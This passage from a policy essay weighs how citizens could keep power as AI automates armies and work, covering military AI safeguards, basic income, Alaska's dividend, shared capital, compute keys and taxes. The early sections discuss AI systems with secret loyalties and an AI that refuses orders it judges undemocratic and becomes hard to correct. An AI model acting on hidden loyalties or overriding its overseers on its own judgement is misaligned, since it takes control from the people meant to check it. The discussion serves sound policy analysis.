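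Fear of losing to a rival could harm democracies more than losing would. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition could easily push them to deploy the weapons before adequate safeguards are ready. If a rival was close behind, a general might choose a robot army with weak safeguards now over one with strong safeguards in two years.

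### Deciding whom AI obeys

If human soldiers protect democracy partly by refusing some orders, AI systems could do the same. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers and governments to set rules for legitimate use, check systems for secret loyalties and give several groups access to the most advanced models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so one compromised company couldn't take over the whole army.

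Cotra makes two proposals of her own. The first would require companies to sell any model they used internally, so that they couldn't keep the best AI to themselves. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to check that they complied. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) already contains a voluntary version of the second proposal, under which Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

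AI that obeyed the law would be a strong defence against a sudden coup, since a coup is illegal. It would be much weaker against a leader who changed the law first. Viktor Orbán rewrote Hungary's constitution with the parliamentary majority the constitution required, and a law-abiding AI would have helped him do it. An AI could instead refuse orders it judged undemocratic, but its judgement would then depend heavily on its developers' idea of democracy, and it would be harder to correct if that judgement was bad. Many safety researchers want AI systems that people can always overrule, but the person overruling them might be planning a coup.

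Splitting the power to overrule would reduce this problem. A country could require several officials from different institutions to approve any change to its military AI, as some countries already require more than one person to launch a nuclear weapon. It could also keep people in jobs that machines do better. If ten thousand human officers could each switch off some of an army's drones, the army would be slower than a fully automated one, but anyone planning a coup would once again have to win those officers over.

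## Would public payments or shared ownership keep citizens' influence?

If people could no longer earn a living by working, a government could pay them instead. Replacing the leverage that work gave them would be harder, because a government that didn't need its citizens could stop the payments. The designs below differ most in what people could do about a cutoff. People could still vote and protest under all of them, so the table lists only what else they could do.

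| Design | How a government could cut people off | What else citizens could do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes | Leave it out of the next budget | Very little |
| Public fund that pays dividends | Spend the fund's earnings on something else | Sue, if the constitution protects the dividend |
| Capital that each person owns | Tax or confiscate people's accounts | Sue, or use their votes as shareholders |
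| Personal rights over computing power | Seize the data centres or override the locks | Withhold the computing power |

### A basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Boix has four objections. In North American trials, it reduced people's incentive to work, and it might give young people less reason to study. Employers might cut wages because the state was topping them up. Voters with permanent jobs might turn against it, since he thinks successful welfare states share risks instead of simply moving money from some people to others.

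The objections about work, study and wages are much weaker under full automation. The objection about voters matters most under partial automation, when many people still work and pay taxes to support those who don't.

A basic income gives people nothing to withhold from the government. Their main protection is that a cut would anger everyone at once, but a government could avoid this by stopping payments only to its critics. A rule that everyone automatically gets the same amount, with a right to appeal to a court, would make such selective cuts harder as long as the government obeyed the courts.

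### Does money make people more active citizens?

Many optimists hope payments would strengthen democracy by giving people the time and confidence to take part in politics, but an American trial found almost no political effect. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, people who received the larger payments were no more likely to vote, and their party loyalty, trust in institutions and support for democracy didn't change significantly. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* rules out an effect on turnout as large as that difference would predict.

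Recipients did come to like their state governor slightly more, even though the governor had nothing to do with the money. The researchers suggest that the money improved people's moods, which made them judge more generously. If so, prosperity could help whoever is in office, whether or not they deserve the credit.

In interviews, people who avoided politics often said it was too hostile, or that they lacked the energy or knowledge for it. One recipient became more involved after making a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic. So money alone may do little to draw people into politics if they have no workplace or club where they might meet such a friend.

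The trial offers little evidence about payments from a government, which people can credit or blame for their income. From 2017, the Finnish government gave a basic income to randomly chosen unemployed people. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen found in *Policy feedback and voter turnout* that this raised turnout, especially among people who vote only sometimes. But Geys and Sørensen found in *The causal effect of affluence on voter turnout* that lottery wins also made Norwegians 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote, even though winners had no reason to credit the government.

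Payments may affect children's future voting more than their parents' voting. In the 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began sharing part of the profits among all its adult members. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) compared these families with others nearby. The payments averaged about $4,700 a year in 2000 dollars and had no effect on whether parents voted. But children from poorer families, who were 13 to 17 when the payments began, became 8 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults. Children from better-off families were unaffected.

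Akee and colleagues think this may be partly because more of the poorer children finished high school on time. The effect might be smaller if schools declined once employers no longer needed educated workers. Even a large rise in turnout would protect people only while elections still decided who governed.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a public fund since 1982. Alaskans amended the state constitution in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the pipeline from Prudhoe Bay. The amendment required the state to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. In 1980 it passed a law to pay residents a yearly dividend from those earnings, and it abolished the state income tax the same year.

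For decades, a formula in state law set the dividend at about half of the fund's average yearly earnings. In 1999 the Democratic governor and most of the Republican-controlled legislature supported using some of the fund's money for public services, according to Reuters' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. Voters defended the dividend, with 83% rejecting the plan in an advisory vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*.

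The dividend was less secure once the state ran short of money. Oil prices fell sharply in 2014, and by 2016 Alaska had a budget deficit of several billion dollars. Lawmakers couldn't agree on how to close it (Bohrer, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*, 2017), so Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. Each resident received $1,022. Walker told reporters that the cut was necessary to preserve future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

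A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, saying that unless Alaskans amended the constitution again, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" (quoted by infonews.ca). One plaintiff warned in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* that governors and legislatures could now ignore the formula.

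Alaska's Permanent Fund pays residents a dividend, but the legislature decides how much. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends and repayment of earlier cuts, but the legislature wouldn't fund all of it. In 2026 the fund reached $91.9 billion, or about $125,000 for every Alaskan. It sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). The legislature set the dividend at $1,000 and added $200 to help with energy costs, according to the governor's office in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Without the energy payment, the dividends cost about $600 million, roughly a sixth of what the fund sent the state.

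Alaska's dividend created voters who wanted to keep it, but they also wanted schools and roads, and most didn't want an income tax. With less oil money, the state couldn't fully meet all these demands, and it has mostly chosen to cut the dividend. These cuts hurt middle- and lower-income families most, as the campaigner Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*. Losing $2,000 takes 10% of a $20,000 income but only 1% of a $200,000 income. An income tax could have spared poorer families and put more of the burden on richer ones.

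Without that tax, Alaskans also have less to withhold from their state government, which now relies largely on investment income. They can still vote their governor out, and federal courts protect their right to do so.

Legal protection seems to have mattered more than popularity. The fund's principal, which Alaska's constitution has protected for fifty years, is still there. The dividend never had that protection, and one veto cut it in half. Some Alaskan politicians, including McCabe in *My writing on the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, still want to add the dividend to the constitution.

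### Capital that people own themselves

A government might find it harder to take an asset that already belonged to its citizens. Boix suggests a "universal basic capital", an idea that goes back to Thomas Paine in the 1790s. Everyone would receive some capital at birth. As adults they could spend the returns but never the capital, so they couldn't squander it.

Russia's experience suggests that it is wise to restrict people from selling their capital. In 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, which helped a small group of businessmen acquire much of the country's industry. But the restriction takes away some of people's leverage, because they couldn't sell their capital or move it abroad if a government threatened to seize it.

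A grant large enough to live on would be expensive but possible. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, someone would need $400,000 to receive $20,000 a year. The government could give each newborn about $166,000, which would grow to that amount in 18 years. With about 3.6 million births a year, this would cost the United States around $600 billion annually, or about 2% of national income.

The delay is a bigger problem. Boix would start the scheme only if AI had created a permanently unemployed class. A baby born that year would wait 18 years for any income, and the adults who had lost their jobs would receive nothing.

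The US government has begun a very small version. Under a 2025 law, it gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028, in an account that invests in company shares. At the same 5% return, the account would hold about $2,400 when the child turned 18 and would then earn about $120 a year.

Altman's 2021 plan would include every adult citizen from the start. Each year, large companies would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and cash to these citizens. If people kept all their shares, the public would own about half of each large company after 28 years.

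Holding half the votes in the largest companies would give citizens real power, because shareholders can replace directors. But citizens could easily lose that power by selling their shares or leaving them with a fund manager who voted as the government wished.

Private ownership doesn't always protect people's assets from a government either. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's government told about three million Hungarians that they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their private pension accounts. Nearly all gave up their accounts, which held about $14 billion. These people still had jobs and could have gone on strike. An unemployed population that relied on the state for other income would find such a threat even harder to resist.

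### Computing power that people could withhold

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sharing wealth isn't enough, because a government can later withhold it. They suggest giving each citizen a unique key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the share or lease it to someone else. Citizens would then have leverage like that of workers, who can refuse to work.

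Suppose citizens' keys controlled half of a country's computing power. If 10% of citizens refused to activate their share, the country would lose 5% of its computing power, which companies could probably manage without. If 60% refused, it would lose 30%, and the government would have a strong reason to negotiate, as it would in a general strike.

This would work only if people could afford to refuse. Someone who lived on the income from leasing their share would need savings or a strike fund, and someone who had signed a ten-year lease couldn't withdraw. The right would also have to cover new machines. If citizens owned half of a country's computing power, and the total doubled every year while their holding stayed the same size, they would own less than 2% within five years.

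Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain who would make the locks or how citizens could check them. A government could secretly keep a master key, or run its police and army on separate computers that no citizen could switch off. It might also seize the data centres and replace the locked chips. These are serious gaps, but this is the only design that would let people heavily penalize rulers without relying on a court or an election.

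Dickens's plan to keep everyone's AI assistants equally capable has a similar aim. He thinks it would need an international agreement, monitoring of AI chips, and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules.

### Promises from AI companies

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested that AI companies should promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. A company would owe nothing until its profits exceeded 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and would give away more as its profits grew beyond that.

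| Company's profits as a share of world output | Portion of the profits in this band that it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, roughly a tenth of its profits. Shared equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each, which would replace very little of anyone's wages in a rich country. The full sum could transform the lives of very poor people if it all went to them.

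O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better. But a tax needs a political majority, whereas their plan only needs companies to sign up. The money could also reach countries that have no AI companies to tax. They worry that companies might avoid paying through clever accounting or break their promise. If a company did either, the people who were supposed to benefit couldn't vote it out.

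In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify how the fund would be financed. Citizens would have a claim on the government, as Alaskans do, so a later government could reduce the payments unless the constitution protected them.

### What governments could tax instead of work

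Most of these schemes need tax revenue, which full automation would cut just as more people needed help. Taxes on employment provide about two-thirds of US government revenue, so if they fell by half, the government would lose about a third of its income.

The US tax system also encourages companies to automate. Dorrell reports Acemoglu's estimate that taxes add about 25% to the cost of employing someone but only about 5% to the cost of software and equipment. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $115. With tax, the worker costs $125 and the machine about $121, so the company buys the machine even though it costs more before tax.

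In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing robots at about the same level as the workers they replace. Boix would use a robot tax to pay for universal basic capital. But it is hard to define a robot or to prove that a company dismissed someone because of automation. A reader of Dorrell's article who had researched the subject called such taxes "among the worst possible policies in most scenarios".

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that as wages shrink, governments could instead rely mainly on taxing what people buy, since people would still spend money wherever it came from. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates. These taxes could raise a lot of money, but they wouldn't give citizens back much leverage. If a government pays someone £100 and takes back £20 when they spend it, that person can't refuse to pay the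 tax without going hungry.

Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on spending might no longer be enough if AI systems ran most of the economy and used most of its resources themselves. Governments would then have to tax the systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a natural resource such as fish, where taking too much now leaves less for later.

For example, suppose the value of a country's machines would grow by 15% a year without tax. If the government takes 12% of their value each year, their value grows by 3%. If it takes 5%, their value grows by 10%.

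| | Revenue at the start | Revenue after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 12% | 12 | 22 |
| Tax of 5% | 5 | 34 |

The lower tax raises less money for the first 13 years and more after that, so patient voters might choose it. But voters who doubted they would still have any power in 13 years would have good reason to choose the higher tax. Secure political rights might therefore make people more willing to let the economy grow.

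### Acting early or waiting

The main reason to act early is that citizens can bargain now but might not be able to later. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine warn against trusting "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power", even a comfortable one.

The owners of AI may also resist less before they know who will get rich. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of making the $5 trillion profit in their example. Its promise would have an expected cost of about $650 million in today's money, only around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Once the company had earned the profit, keeping the promise would cost $488 billion a year.

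Ownership schemes also take time to build up. Universal basic capital would pay nothing for 18 years, and Altman's plan would take 28 years to give the public half of the largest companies. The Cherokee payments didn't affect voting until the children who benefited had grown up.

There are also good reasons to wait. Wages may keep rising for decades if some tasks prove hard to automate, and a generous basic income might then discourage work that the economy still needs. Heavy taxes on AI could slow the growth that is supposed to pay for these policies. A government could also pick the wrong asset, since competition might shift profits from AI companies to the owners of land and power stations.

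Voters may not want such schemes yet either. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found some evidence that people who received $1,000 a month came to see work as more important and to think the government should require it before helping people.

Most of these reasons for waiting are about how much to pay and what to tax, so a country could decide now who would be entitled to a share and postpone most of the cost. It could pass a tax that stayed at zero while most people earned good wages and rose automatically if workers' share of national income collapsed, much as the Windfall Clause costs a company nothing until its profits become enormous.

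A later government could repeal an ordinary law like this before it took effect, so the promise would be safer in a constitution. In the United States, an amendment normally needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The promise would therefore be very hard to pass while many people doubt they will ever need it, but almost as hard to repeal once they need it.
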